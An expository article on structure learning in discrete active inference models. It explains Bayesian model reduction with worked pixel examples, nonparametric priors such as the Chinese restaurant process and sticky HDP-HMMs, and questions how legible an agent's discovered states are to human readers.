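# Learned model structure in active inference, and whether people can read it

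## Explicit models, discovered states and what it means to read them

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. It grew out of neuroscience, largely through the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. The theory says that an agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what the agent observes. The agent uses the same model to infer the state of its surroundings, predict what comes next and plan. Much of the current work uses a discrete version, in which time runs in steps and every variable takes one of a finite list of values. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics of that version.

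Designers of active inference agents often describe them as readable, in contrast to neural networks, largely because a discrete model consists of probability tables that anyone can print. This was easy to accept when people wrote the models by hand, usually for a single task. Newer agents build part of the model themselves, adding and removing states as data come in, and it is much less obvious that a person can read the result.

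### A small agent and its parts

*Supervised structure learning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy game in which the agent sees a grid of nine by nine pixels, each black or white. One of three shapes appears somewhere in the grid, and the agent can move it one pixel at a time, up, down or sideways. A shape that leaves the grid at one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Each shape has its own target position, and a separate reward signal becomes more likely the closer the shape is to its target. The agent therefore has to work out which shape it sees and where the shape is, then move it to its target.

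The agent observes only pixels and has to infer the scene they show, such as "shape 2, row 4, column 7". Row, column and shape are separate hidden variables, usually called factors, and each value a factor can take is a hidden state. Here the row and column factors have nine states each, and the shape factor has three. These combine into 243 possible scenes, but because the model represents each factor separately, it needs only 21 states.

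A path is the variable that selects which transition rule a factor follows as its state changes over time. The row and column factors each have three paths (stay, move one way, move the other). The shape factor has only one, since a shape never turns into another shape. In this game the agent controls the movement paths, but *From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) also treats paths as hidden variables that the agent may have to infer, so a path can describe movement that the agent doesn't control.

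Two sets of tables connect the observations, hidden states and paths. The likelihood tensor, A, gives the probability of each observation under each combination of hidden states, such as the probability that a certain pixel is black when shape 2 is in row 4 and column 7. The transition tensor, B, gives the probability of the next state given the current state and the path. Under the "stay" path, for example, each state leads to itself. Even in this toy game, A has nearly 40,000 entries when laid out as a single table, while B has about 500.

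The agent also needs preferences. In active inference, a preference is a probability distribution over observations. The model assigns high probability to the outcomes its designer wants, and the agent picks actions that bring them about. In the toy game, the designers set the prior probability of a reward about fifty times as high as that of no reward. Notation differs between papers. *One Agent per Zone* (2026), about a controller for heating and ventilation in buildings, uses C for preferences, whereas Friston's recent papers use C for the prior probabilities of paths.

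Finally, the agent has to learn the numbers in A and B. It does so by keeping Dirichlet counts, running tallies of how often states and outcomes occurred together. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, spell out the rule. When an outcome occurs, the agent adds to the tally for that outcome under each state, and the amount it adds is the probability it gives to having been in that state. If the agent is 70% sure that the shape was in row 4 and 30% sure that it was in row 5, the tallies go up by 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing a tally by the total for its state gives the learned probability. The size of the total matters too. Tallies of 1 and 1 and tallies of 100 and 100 both put a pixel's chance of being black at one half, but the second pair will hardly budge after another observation. (The rule is an approximation, since the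 exact posterior does not have this convenient form.)

### What the agent minimises

How good is a model of this kind? The standard Bayesian answer is its model evidence, the probability that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over everything it leaves unknown. Evidence is usually too expensive to compute, so the agent works with variational free energy, an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the evidence:

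F = KL( Q(s, u, A) ‖ P(s, u, A) ) − E( ln P(o | s, u, A) )

Here o stands for observations, s for states, u for paths and A for the likelihood table. P is the generative model, Q is the agent's current beliefs (meaning only probabilities), E is an average taken under Q, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term, complexity, is how far the agent has to move its beliefs from where they started. The second, accuracy, is how well those beliefs account for the observations. Free energy is therefore low when the beliefs fit the observations well without much revision.

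A model can have low complexity and still be hard to understand. The complexity term is a distance between distributions, whereas a person who wants to read the model cares about other things, such as how many states it has. Da Costa and colleagues point out that adding a state can make a model less complex if the new state lets many other beliefs stay near their priors.

Variational free energy deals with data the agent already has. For choosing what to do next, the agent scores each path by its expected free energy, and lower is again better:

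G(u) = − E( KL( Q(s | o, u) ‖ Q(s | u) ) ) − E( KL( Q(A | s, o, u) ‖ Q(A | s, u) ) ) − E( ln P(o | c) )

The first term is the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states, and the second is the information it expects to gain about the likelihood table. The third measures how well the expected observations agree with the agent's preferences, c. All three carry a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G looks for informative observations as well as preferred ones. In the toy game, the agent searched for information first. After roughly 80 trials it had tried every position and had little left to learn, and by about 300 it moved each shape to its target and left it there.

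Expected free energy can also score proposed changes to the model itself, which is its role in structure discovery. The theory does not require it, though. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives the discrete version without it, using standard approximation methods.

### States, parameters and structure

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things an agent of this kind may not know. It may not know the current states, such as where the shape is, and working them out is called inference. It may not know the parameters, which are the probabilities in A and B, and estimating them is called learning. Or it may not know the structure, which is how many factors there are, how many states and paths each one has, and what depends on what. Settling that is called selection, or structure learning.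 Beliefs about states change with every observation, parameters change more slowly, and structure changes most slowly.

An algorithm can change the structure of a discrete model in a few ways. It can add a state, a path or a factor when new data require it, remove a component that contributes too little, or stack models into a hierarchy. Bayesian model reduction handles removal by scoring the simpler model without refitting it. The toy-game agent began with one state and built all three factors from a stream of images.

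"Structure learning" also covers some simpler cases. In the 2025 paper, the agent already has a model of its puzzle and lacks only the rule for a correct answer. It finds the rule by eliminating candidates from a set that the researchers restricted in advance. People chose what the states meant before the agent started, and selecting among the candidates doesn't change those meanings. A model is harder to read when the states themselves are new.

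### The claim of explicit semantics

The 2023 paper lists five advantages of discrete models over networks trained by backpropagation. The first, examined here, is that explainability "is assured by equipping discrete states (and paths) with an explicit human-interpretable semantics".

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) go further in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, writing that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem" because it gives direct access to the agent's beliefs and to how they change. They add that the factors carry explicit labels, so an auditor can read each factor's contribution off the structure. They also propose agents that report on their own states. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) makes the more modest claim that representations with few dimensions, in which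 separate causes stay separate, are easier for people to interpret than generic ones. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which models how people use data visualisations, calls an active inference model a "transparent specification" of how uncertainty, memory and action interact. The designer specifies all of that model, including its factors, tables and preferences.

Much of this comes from researchers at VERSES, a Los Angeles company that develops active inference agents, and so far it is mostly argument based on how the models are built. Albarracin and colleagues propose an architecture but do not test whether people can read it.

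The argument also conflates having access to an agent's beliefs with knowing what they mean. The beliefs are explicit probabilities over listed states, whoever or whatever made the list, which is a real advantage over a network in which nobody knows where to look for a belief. But learning that an agent gives 93% to state 14 of factor 3 explains nothing unless we know what that state represents. The quoted sentence makes explainability depend on "equipping" the states with a semantics, which somebody has to supply.

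### Where the names come from

When a person writes the model, they name its factors and states, so nobody has to discover what these mean. The worked example in van Oostrum and colleagues is an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that indicates which arm. Their model has a factor called "Location", with states such as "left arm" and "cue location", and another called "Reward condition". The heating controller in *One Agent per Zone* is a current example, with factors such as temperature and occupancy.

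But the names don't affect the mathematics. A state is just a position in a list, and the agent would behave identically if someone replaced "left arm" with "3" throughout. Like comments in a computer program, the names can go out of date. If the agent keeps learning its tables after the designer has named the factors, nothing in the learning rule ensures that a state called "occupied" will keep tracking whether anyone is in the room.

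When an algorithm adds the states, no comments explain what they mean. The 2023 paper's model of handwritten digits is an example. The researchers gave the model the digit shown in each training image, so the ten states of the digit factor have names, "0" to "9". They left the algorithm to find the writing styles, up to 128 per digit. For most digits it found about fifty common styles and a tail of rare ones, all identified only by number. One can display the image that style 31 of the digit 8 predicts and perhaps see that it leans to the left, but this doesn't establish that the lean is what distinguishes it from style 30.

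*AXIOM* (2025), an agent that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps, mixes the two kinds more finely. Its designers fixed in advance which numbers describe an object's position, colour and size, so those have names from the start. The agent itself discovers the types of object and the kinds of motion. Each kind of motion is a small set of equations with an index, to which the researchers attached descriptions like "ball in free flight", which is apt enough. The paper lists interpretability among the agent's strengths, but that claim was developed for hand-written models, and some of this model's states are discovered.

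A discovered state also doesn't have to correspond to anything people have a word for. Da Costa and colleagues say that hidden states "may or may not exist in the external world". The agent keeps a state because it helps to explain the data without adding too much complexity. Often the simplest explanation will be a real object or position, which would make the state easier for people to read, but it could also be half of one object together with the shadow of another. Any name that someone later gives the state is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing.

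### Four tests of legibility

Legibility is how well a person can say what a discovered state stands for and use that reading to predict what the agent will do. The four working tests below are specific to this reference and are not standard in the field.

First, someone should be able to name the state. The evidence for a name comes from the tables, which show what the state predicts and what tends to follow it, and from the occasions when the agent infers it. For the toy game, Friston and colleagues drew the learned likelihoods as maps over the grid, and the maps resemble the responses of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The maps make "row" and "column" easy names to give, though it helped that the researchers had built the game and knew what to look for.

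The whole model should also be small enough to survey. Twenty-one states and seven paths fit on a page. The digit model had more than two million likelihood parameters before pruning, and a reader who could name all its styles might still not understand how it would treat unfamiliar handwriting. There is no sharp cut-off in size, and good factors help a great deal, as the drop from 243 scenes to 21 states shows.

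A third test is whether the same structure returns on a new run, ignoring differences in how the states are numbered. It may not, since the 2023 paper stresses that the order of the training data affects what the algorithm can find. The toy-game agent first saw one shape at rest in each of the nine rows of a single column, and then the same shape moving up and down. The same procedure followed along a single row, with movement left and right, and the other shapes came only after that. If a different order or random seed gives different states, a reader has to start afresh with every agent, which would make reading much less useful even though each agent could still be read.

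The last test is prediction, which I think is the most demanding on any account of reading. A person should be able to use the named reading to predict what the agent will do, preferably in a situation that wasn't used to choose the names.

Suppose the shape in the toy game changes halfway through. B gives the third factor, "shape", a single path, on which every shape stays as it is. Such a change is therefore almost impossible under the model, and the agent might well carry on towards the old target. Someone who knows only that the factor means "shape" would expect the agent to head for the new shape's target. To predict its behaviour, they would also need to know how the model lets the factor's states change.

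## Removing states and connections: the mathematics of Bayesian model reduction

Bayesian model reduction tests whether deleting a table entry, a state or a whole factor would improve a model. It compares the evidence for the larger and smaller models without fitting the smaller one to the data, because it needs only the two models' priors and the posterior of the larger one. Fitting every smaller model would soon take a lot of computation, since twenty table entries that can each be kept or deleted already allow about a million of them.

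### The derivation

Bayesian model reduction treats a deletion as a change of prior. The larger, full model and the smaller, reduced model have the same parameters, θ, and the same likelihood, P(o | θ), which is the probability of the observations o given θ. They differ only in their priors, the distributions over θ before any data arrive. The full model's prior, P(θ), lets a parameter take many values, while the reduced model's prior, P′(θ), holds it at or near one value, usually zero. A parameter fixed at zero remains in the equations but has no effect.

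Bayes' rule holds for both models:

P(θ | o) = P(o | θ) P(θ) / P(o)

P′(θ | o) = P(o | θ) P′(θ) / P′(o)

Here P(o) is the evidence for the full model and P′(o) the evidence for the reduced one. Dividing the second line by the first cancels the shared likelihood:

P′(θ | o) / P(θ | o) = [ P′(θ) / P(θ) ] × [ P(o) / P′(o) ]

Now multiply both sides by P(θ | o) and integrate over θ. The left side becomes 1, because a posterior is a probability distribution, and a little rearranging gives

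P′(o) / P(o) = E( P′(θ) / P(θ) )

where E is an average taken under the full model's posterior. For each possible value of θ, one works out how much more weight the reduced prior gives it than the full prior does, and then averages these ratios over what the full model believes after the data. If those beliefs have settled where the reduced prior puts its weight, the average exceeds 1 and the reduced model has more evidence. The data enter only through the posterior, so nobody has to go back to them.

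The ratio is defined only if the full prior gives some probability to every value that the reduced prior allows. A reduced model is therefore always nested in the full one.

### Counts and a worked example

When the agent's beliefs about its tables take the form of Dirichlet counts, the average has an exact formula. Write a for the full model's prior counts, a′ for the reduced model's prior counts, and a⁺ for the full model's posterior counts, which are the prior counts plus the tallies from the data. Then

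ΔF = ln B(a⁺) + ln B(a′) − ln B(a) − ln B(a⁺ + a′ − a)

The last term contains the reduced model's posterior counts, which are the same tallies added to the reduced model's prior counts instead of the full model's. B is the multivariate beta function, which is the product of the gamma function Γ evaluated at each count, divided by Γ of the total count. Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and for a whole number n it equals (n − 1)!. The formula scores one column of a table at a time, where a column covers the outcomes under one combination of states, and the scores of separate columns are added together.

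ΔF is the free energy of the reduced model minus that of the full model, or ln P(o) − ln P′(o), so a negative value favours the reduced model. It is measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat means the evidence for one model is about 2.7 times that for the other. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) and *From pixels to planning* (Friston and colleagues) use this convention. But *Bayesian model reduction* (Friston, Parr and Zeidman, 2018) defines free energy with the opposite sign, so there a positive ΔF favours the reduced model.

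Suppose an agent in some state of the toy game watches one pixel that can be black or white. The full model starts with counts of (1, 1) for black and white, under which every probability of black is equally likely. The reduced model starts with (1, 0.1), which nearly rules out white. In one case the agent sees black eight times and never sees white, and in the other it sees black six times and white twice.

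| Term | Data (8, 0) | Data (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ln B(a⁺) | ln B(9, 1) = −2.197 | ln B(7, 3) = −5.529 |
| + ln B(a′) | ln B(1, 0.1) = 2.303 | ln B(1, 0.1) = 2.303 |
| − ln B(a) | ln B(1, 1) = 0 | ln B(1, 1) = 0 |
| − ln B(a⁺ + a′ − a) | ln B(9, 0.1) = 2.038 | ln B(7, 2.1) = −4.195 |
| ΔF | −2.197 + 2.303 − 0 − 2.038 = −1.93 | −5.529 + 2.303 − 0 + 4.195 = +0.97 |

After eight black pixels, the reduced model's log evidence is 1.93 nats higher than the full model's, and after the mixed data it is 0.97 nats lower. The first figure can be checked directly. The full model gives a run of eight black pixels a probability of 1/9, or 0.111, and the reduced model gives it 0.768, which is 6.9 times as much. The natural logarithm of 6.9 is 1.93.

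The score is quite sensitive to exceptions. With seven black pixels and one white, the reduced model scores 0.37 nats below the full model. However, a single black pixel is enough to put it 0.60 nats ahead. That is too little evidence to justify deleting anything, so users often set a threshold. *Post hoc Bayesian model selection* (Friston and Penny, 2011) mentions the usual threshold of three nats, or odds of about twenty to one. Reaching it in this example would take 29 black pixels in a row.

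Accepting the reduction also changes what the agent expects. After eight black pixels, the full model gives white a 10% probability next time and the reduced model gives it about 1%, so the reduced model predicts much worse if white does appear.

### Where the method came from

Friston and Penny developed the method for brain imaging, where researchers fit models of how brain regions influence one another and want to know which connections they can leave out. They worked with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, in which shrinking a connection's prior variance towards zero removes the connection. They presented the theory as a simple consequence of known results. One of these is the Savage–Dickey ratio, a formula that statisticians use to test whether a parameter has one exact value, such as zero:

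P′(o) / P(o) = P(θ = 0 | o) / P(θ = 0)

The general result takes this form when the reduced prior puts all its weight on a single point. The right-hand side compares the full model's posterior density at zero with its prior density there.

In the pixel example, let θ be the probability of white. The full prior has a density of 1 at θ = 0, and after eight black pixels the posterior has a density of 9 there. The ratio is 9, a gain of 2.20 nats, compared with 1.93 for the softer prior. After the mixed data, the posterior density at θ = 0 is zero, because the two white pixels would be impossible if white had zero probability. This is a reason to leave a small count in place. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston and colleagues set the counts they remove to zero or to a small value such as 1/32.

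In their 2018 paper, Friston, Parr and Zeidman collect the formulas for other distributions. They credit the Dirichlet version, the one that matters for discrete agents, to a 2017 paper by Friston and others on curiosity and insight.

The shortcut gives the exact difference in evidence when the posterior is exact and the priors have the right form, as in the pixel example. Otherwise it is an approximation. Friston and Penny reported reasonable results for mildly nonlinear models but had not established how accurate it is for strongly nonlinear ones. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, add that the method holds the estimated noise level fixed, whereas fitting each model afresh would re-estimate it. The method has worked fairly well in brain imaging, and *Linking structural and effective brain connectivity* (2018) describes the results as generally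 consistent with those of conventional fitting.

A problem specific to discrete agents is that the formula doesn't account for how the model affects the tallies. The agent in the pixel example knew which state it was in, but usually an agent has to infer this, and its tallies record those inferences. If it had used the reduced model from the start, it might have assigned the same observations to different states.

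### Searching among the reduced models

Scoring a reduced model takes little computation, but someone still has to choose which models to score. With few parameters, a computer can score every combination. Friston and Penny took four explanatory variables that had generated simulated data, added eight irrelevant ones, scored all 4,096 combinations in under a second and recovered the right four. But a network of eight brain regions has 64 possible connections, which allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ reduced models, too many to score them all.

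For spaces of that size, the usual method is a greedy search, which takes the best step available at each stage and doesn't go back. *Impaired consciousness is linked to changes in effective connectivity* (2015), a brain-imaging study, describes the routine. The program removes each parameter on its own and picks the eight whose removal reduces the evidence least. It then scores all 256 ways of keeping or dropping those eight. In Friston and Penny's version, the program deletes the redundant parameters and repeats the process until it finds no more to remove.

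This kind of search can miss good models. Two parameters might cancel each other out, so that removing either one makes the model worse but removing both would improve it. Because the program ranks parameters by the effect of removing each one alone, it may never try removing both. When two parameters do nearly the same job, a slight difference in the data can determine which one the program keeps, so a new run may not find the same structure.

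Two simulations in the 2018 paper show what a greedy search can recover. In the first, Friston and colleagues generated data from ten explanatory variables and fitted a model that also contained ten irrelevant ones. The search removed all ten irrelevant variables, but it also removed one real variable whose effect was too small to detect through the noise. The best model had a probability of 84%. The second-best model, at 14.6%, lacked one more real variable.

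The second simulation used a network of eight nodes, and the search recovered every connection except the one from node 7 to node 8. The input from node 6 explained node 8's activity well enough, so the extra connection was not worth its complexity. An influence may therefore still exist when a pruned model leaves it out, because a missing connection means only that the data did not justify including it.

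The same approach can remove whole states. In another demonstration from the 2018 paper, the data came from five clusters of points and the model started with eight. For each cluster in turn, the algorithm scored a reduced prior that made the cluster very improbable, and it removed the cluster if the evidence rose. This left six clusters, one too many. A separate rule then reduced the number to five by merging any two clusters whose distributions were less than three nats apart, a threshold set by the researchers. The game-playing agent AXIOM also merges clusters in pairs. Merging saves a reader from having to work out what distinguishes two nearly identical states, but the result depends on which pairs the program tries and on when it counts two states as the same.

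### The comparison with sleep

Reduction needs no new data, so an agent can do it while otherwise idle. This has led researchers to compare it with sleep. Da Costa and colleagues liken removing parameters to the decay of synapses (the connections between neurons) and to processes in REM sleep.

The main biological support comes from Tononi and Cirelli's work on synapses. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2020) cites it as suggesting that many, though not all, of the day's increases in synaptic strength weaken during sleep. This fits the comparison only loosely. If every synapse weakened by the same proportion, the nearest equivalent in a discrete model would be shrinking all the Dirichlet counts together, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged and only makes the agent less sure of them. Reduction instead removes particular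 parameters because the evidence favours removing them. Weakening of many but not all increases is compatible with that kind of selection, but it doesn't show how the brain selects.

The rest of the support comes from simulations. In the 2017 work on curiosity and insight, an agent had to discover the rule that determined which of three colours was correct. It learned more efficiently when it reduced its model after each round of feedback, although the researchers had already limited the kinds of rule it could consider.

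Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, apply model reduction to insight. Their simulated agent sorts cards by a hidden rule. When it reduces its model, its behaviour and confidence change abruptly, much as psychologists describe in people who suddenly see a solution. The researchers note that the agent commits to the reduced model on the evidence so far, and that later evidence may contradict it. The simulation shows that reduction can produce such a change. It remains a hypothesis that people's brains do something similar, asleep or awake.

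### Sparse is not the same as meaningful

Reduction searches the candidates for the model with the most evidence. When it works, the result has equal or better evidence than the original and is sparser, which makes it easier to read. If a state leads to one outcome with near certainty, its column in the table is easier to take in than a column with thirty small entries. For a large model such as the digit model, which Friston and colleagues also pruned, reduction can determine whether anyone can survey it at all.

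ΔF depends only on counts, so Bayesian model reduction will keep a state that helps enough to explain the data, even if that state matches no human concept.

A simulation in *Federated inference and belief sharing* shows that a model's connections can be sparse without being meaningful. Three agents watch something move between nine locations and tell each other where they think it is. The tables that link locations to "words" (numbered signals) start out random. The algorithm proposes new priors that would make these links more precise, then mixes them with the old ones according to how well each explains the data.

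After 512 episodes the tables were sparse, the three agents agreed, and nearly every location had its own word, though locations 5 and 6 shared one. The vocabulary was completely different from the one that Friston and colleagues had given the agents in an earlier simulation, so the two groups could not have understood each other. Sparsity made the dictionary short, but a person can translate the new words only because the researchers had defined the nine locations in advance.

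A learned model can also get its meaning from the list of candidates. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, an agent sees three coloured balls, one at a time, and has to learn which colour to choose. Each of the 432 combinations of hidden states could be right or wrong, so there are 2⁴³² possible rules. The researchers first required exactly one correct response for each arrangement of balls, which left 2¹⁰⁸ rules. They then required that response to match the colour of one of the balls, which left 3²⁷. Finally, they required the colour of a single ball to determine which ball to match.

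That left 81 candidates, which the agent compared by reduction while choosing experiments to tell them apart. The winning rule is easy to put into words: if the centre ball is red, choose the colour of the left ball, and so on. But the designers built that form into all 81 candidates. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints can exclude the true rule, and they call the choice of candidates an outstanding issue.

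Restricting the candidates is also necessary for statistical reasons. Friston and Penny point out that if the search can choose any prior after seeing the data, the winning prior puts all its weight on the values that fit best. In the mixed data, with six black pixels and two white, a prior that fixes the probability of black at exactly 75% beats the full model by 1.03 nats, but only because the 75% was taken from the data. The evidence score guards against needless complexity only when the candidate priors are chosen independently of the data.

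Every candidate must also be obtainable by changing the full model's priors. Suppose the toy-game agent had factors for row and column but none for shape. Reduction could remove an unneeded row or some of the links between positions and pixels, but it could not add a shape factor, because no change to the existing priors would create one. Even with the best reduced model, the agent would still treat the three shapes as noisy versions of a single blurred shape.

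## Adding states: spare slots, nonparametric priors and information gain

An agent whose model lacks a shape factor can get one only by expanding its model. Da Costa and colleagues define model expansion as adopting a more complex model if, and only if, the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. The agent faces this decision with every observation, which may belong to a state already in the model or to a new one.

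Choosing whichever model has more evidence assumes that old and new causes were equally likely before the agent saw the data. In *Supervised structure learning*, Friston and colleagues point out that this assumption soon becomes a poor one, because the more examples an agent has seen, the less likely the next is to be of a new kind. An algorithm therefore needs a prior probability of novelty as well as the evidence, and researchers have set that prior in quite different ways.

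### Spare slots

The simplest way to add states is to give the agent spare ones and leave them blank. Smith and colleagues do this in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*. Their agent sees animals that are big or small, gray or colourful, and have either wings or gills. Its animal factor has eight states, one for each combination of features. A blank state, or slot, has an almost flat column in the likelihood table, so it gives every feature a probability of about one half.

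Suppose the agent knows seven of the animals but has never seen a parrot, which is big, colourful and winged. Suppose also that the column for each known animal has 95% on each feature that the animal has. A hawk differs from a parrot only in colour, so the parrot's features have a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045, under the hawk state. Under the blank slot, their probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The parakeet and the whale shark also differ from a parrot in one feature. If all eight states were equally likely beforehand, then after seeing a parrot the agent assigns 47% to the blank slot and about 17% each to the hawk, the parakeet and the whale shark.

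The ordinary learning rule then adds 0.47 to the slot's tallies for "big", "colourful" and "wings", so the slot predicts the next parrot a little better and takes a larger share of it. The table never changes size, which is why Smith and colleagues speak of "effective" expansion. They also start each slot with a little random noise, because two blank slots would otherwise take equal shares of everything and never differ.

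Whether the agent uses a spare slot depends on how sharp the existing states are. If the columns for the known states gave each feature a probability of only 80%, the agent would assign the parrot to the hawk state with slightly higher probability than to the spare slot, and could end up with a single state for big birds. This happened in some of the simulations.

The designer also chooses the number of slots. Different causes have to share a state if there are too few, and the agent may learn duplicates if there are too many. An agent with eight blank states that saw only one kind of bird and one kind of fish kept two or three copies of each, even after model reduction. Smith and colleagues leave open how an agent could find the right number for itself, and suggest that evolution may have set it in animals. They like the scheme partly because its learning rule resembles known changes in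 synapses, but they know of no direct evidence that the brain keeps unused cortical columns in reserve.

### The Chinese restaurant process

A nonparametric prior has no fixed number of slots. The best-known example is the Chinese restaurant process, which Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, explain with a restaurant that has infinitely many tables. Customers arrive one at a time and tend to join tables that are already popular, but sometimes a customer starts a new table. The customers stand for observations and the tables for states. For the nth observation,

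P(existing state k) = m / (n − 1 + α)

P(new state) = α / (n − 1 + α)

where m is the number of earlier observations in state k, and α, the concentration parameter, is a positive number that controls how readily new states appear.

With α = 1, the second observation has a one-in-two chance of starting a new state, the tenth a one-in-ten chance and the thousandth a one-in-a-thousand chance. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of states, which is about 7.5 after 1,000 observations. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of observations, but it depends heavily on α:

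| α | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 46.7 | 69.6 |

These figures describe the prior, before the algorithm has looked at what the observations contain. To place an actual observation, the algorithm multiplies each state's prior probability by how well that state predicts the observation. Suppose 60 of the first 100 observations belong to one state. With α = 1, that state's prior probability is 60 times that of a new state, so a new state must predict the next observation more than 60 times as well to be the more probable of the two. With α = 10, it must predict the observation more than six times as well.

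The prior probability of a grouping doesn't depend on the order of the observations, a property called exchangeability. With α = 1, the chance that the first two of three observations share a state while the third has its own is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3, or one sixth. The chance that the first and third share a state while the second has its own is also one sixth. An algorithm that assigns each observation to a state permanently can still be sensitive to order, because early assignments affect later ones. *AXIOM* grows its model this way, with a threshold that plays the role of α.

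Stick-breaking describes the same prior through the long-run frequencies of the states. The procedure starts with a stick of length 1 and breaks off a random fraction, whose length is the frequency of the first state. It then breaks a random fraction off what remains for the second state, and continues without end. The fractions come from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the pieces have average lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first four use up more than 90% of the stick on average. With α = 4, that takes eleven pieces. There are infinitely many states, but most are so rare that a finite dataset will never include them.

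An algorithm can also learn α from the data, provided someone gives α a prior of its own. This makes the result less dependent on a single guess, though the designer still chooses the prior. (How far more data would weaken the designer's influence is a question for proof, and examples can't answer it.)

A well-supported cluster still needs interpreting. Gershman and Blei apply the method to response times in a decision experiment, where the clusters might correspond to different cognitive processes. They warn that showing those processes exist would take further experiments.

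### States that persist

The Chinese restaurant process groups observations but ignores their order. A hidden Markov model is the usual tool for modelling order, and each of its hidden states has its own probabilities for the next state. In active inference terms, it is a discrete model with one factor, one path and no actions.

*The Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen, 2001) removes the limit on the number of states. The next state is usually one that has followed the current state before, chosen in proportion to how often it has done so, with extra weight on staying in the current state. Otherwise, the model uses a tally shared by all states. It either picks a state in proportion to how often it has been chosen from this tally before, or creates a new one. Without the shared tally, new states created from one state could not be reached from the other existing states.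 Three parameters control how long states last, how sparse the transition table is and how many states to expect.

In 2006 Teh and others gave this idea a firmer mathematical basis with the hierarchical Dirichlet process, but their version left out the bonus for staying in the same state. *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2009) tackles the task of working out from a recording of a meeting who spoke when, without knowing how many people were present. Ideally, each hidden state would be one speaker, but the model without the bonus tended to split a speaker into several states and switch rapidly among them.

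For example, suppose a speaker makes two sounds, equally often and in random order. A model can describe this with one lasting state that produces both sounds, or with two states that produce one sound each and switch half the time. Once fitted, both descriptions give each sound a probability of one half, so they fit the sounds equally well. Without the bonus, the prior treats staying in a state like any other transition and does little to discourage switching. Each switch also adds to the tallies that make further switching likely.

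Fox and colleagues restored the bonus as a parameter, κ, which gives the "sticky" model its name. The expected probability of moving from state j to state k becomes

( αβ + κ ) / ( α + κ ) if k is the same state as j, and αβ / ( α + κ ) if it is not

where β is the overall frequency of state k and α now controls how closely each state's transitions follow those frequencies. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the expected chance of staying is 10% without the bonus. With κ = 9 it is 91%.

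One test used data generated from five long-lasting states and a vocabulary of 20 symbols. After 30,000 rounds of sampling, the original model still produced sequences that jumped between redundant states. These sequences had negligible probability under the sticky model. The splitting of states was worse with symbols than with numerical measurements, because symbols, unlike numbers, can't be close in value. Discrete active inference models mostly work with such symbols, so they are probably prone to the same problem.

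On 21 recorded meetings, the original model had an error rate of 23.9%, compared with 17.8% for the sticky model. The sticky model did slightly better than the best system in a 2007 competition, which had an error rate of 18.4%, but it needed a much longer run on one difficult meeting to reach 17.8%. The original model almost always fitted the recordings more closely, because its redundant speakers could adapt to small variations in a voice. Choosing between the two models by fit alone would therefore have favoured the original.

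The improvement depends on assuming that whoever is speaking will probably keep speaking. For the meetings, the researchers used a prior that put about 99% of each state's transition weight on staying in that state, which is reasonable because speakers rarely change several times a second. With a weaker prior, the model also worked on simulated data in which the state changed more often than not, so a prior that favors staying need not rule out fast changes when the data contain them.

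Designers often cap the number of states as well, because exact calculation with infinitely many is not feasible. Fox and colleagues set the cap at 15, well above the usual four to six speakers, and the model never came close to using all 15 states. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses the sticky model to track people's emotional states, and bases its cap partly on the number of states at which a simpler model began to perform worse.

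### Information gain as a prior over models

Friston and colleagues take the prior for novelty from active inference itself. They treat choosing a model as an action, and actions have an expected free energy. For the handwritten digits, where the algorithm has to decide whether an image shows a new writing style, the full score is

ln P(m | o) − ln P(m′ | o) = ΔF + ΔG + ΔH

Here m is the current model, m′ is the model with an extra state, and o is the new observation. A positive total favours the current model and a negative total favours the extra state.

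ΔF is the log evidence for the current model minus that for the larger one. The current model assigns the observation to its most likely existing state, while the larger model assigns it to the new state.

ΔG is the difference in expected free energy. When the agent has no preferences, it depends only on mutual information, which measures how much the state reveals about the outcome. Suppose each image is a single pixel. If one state covers equal numbers of black and white images, knowing the state reveals nothing about the pixel, so the mutual information is zero. Splitting it into an always-black state and an always-white state raises the mutual information to 0.69 nats. If only one image in 51 is white, the same split adds just 0.10 nats. The term therefore favors states with distinct predictions, especially if the agent uses them often.

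A model also counts as more plausible in advance if it can explain the outcomes the agent prefers. Two agents with the same data but different goals could therefore end up with different states, and a reader would need to know the goals to understand why.

The paper is inconsistent about how to apply ΔG. Two of its equations imply opposite signs, though the text makes clear that a loss of mutual information should count against a new state. The formula above adds ΔG to the evidence, so a large gain in information could bring in a state that the evidence alone does not support. The paper's pseudocode rules this out by first checking that the evidence supports the new state, then accepting it only if expected free energy also improves.

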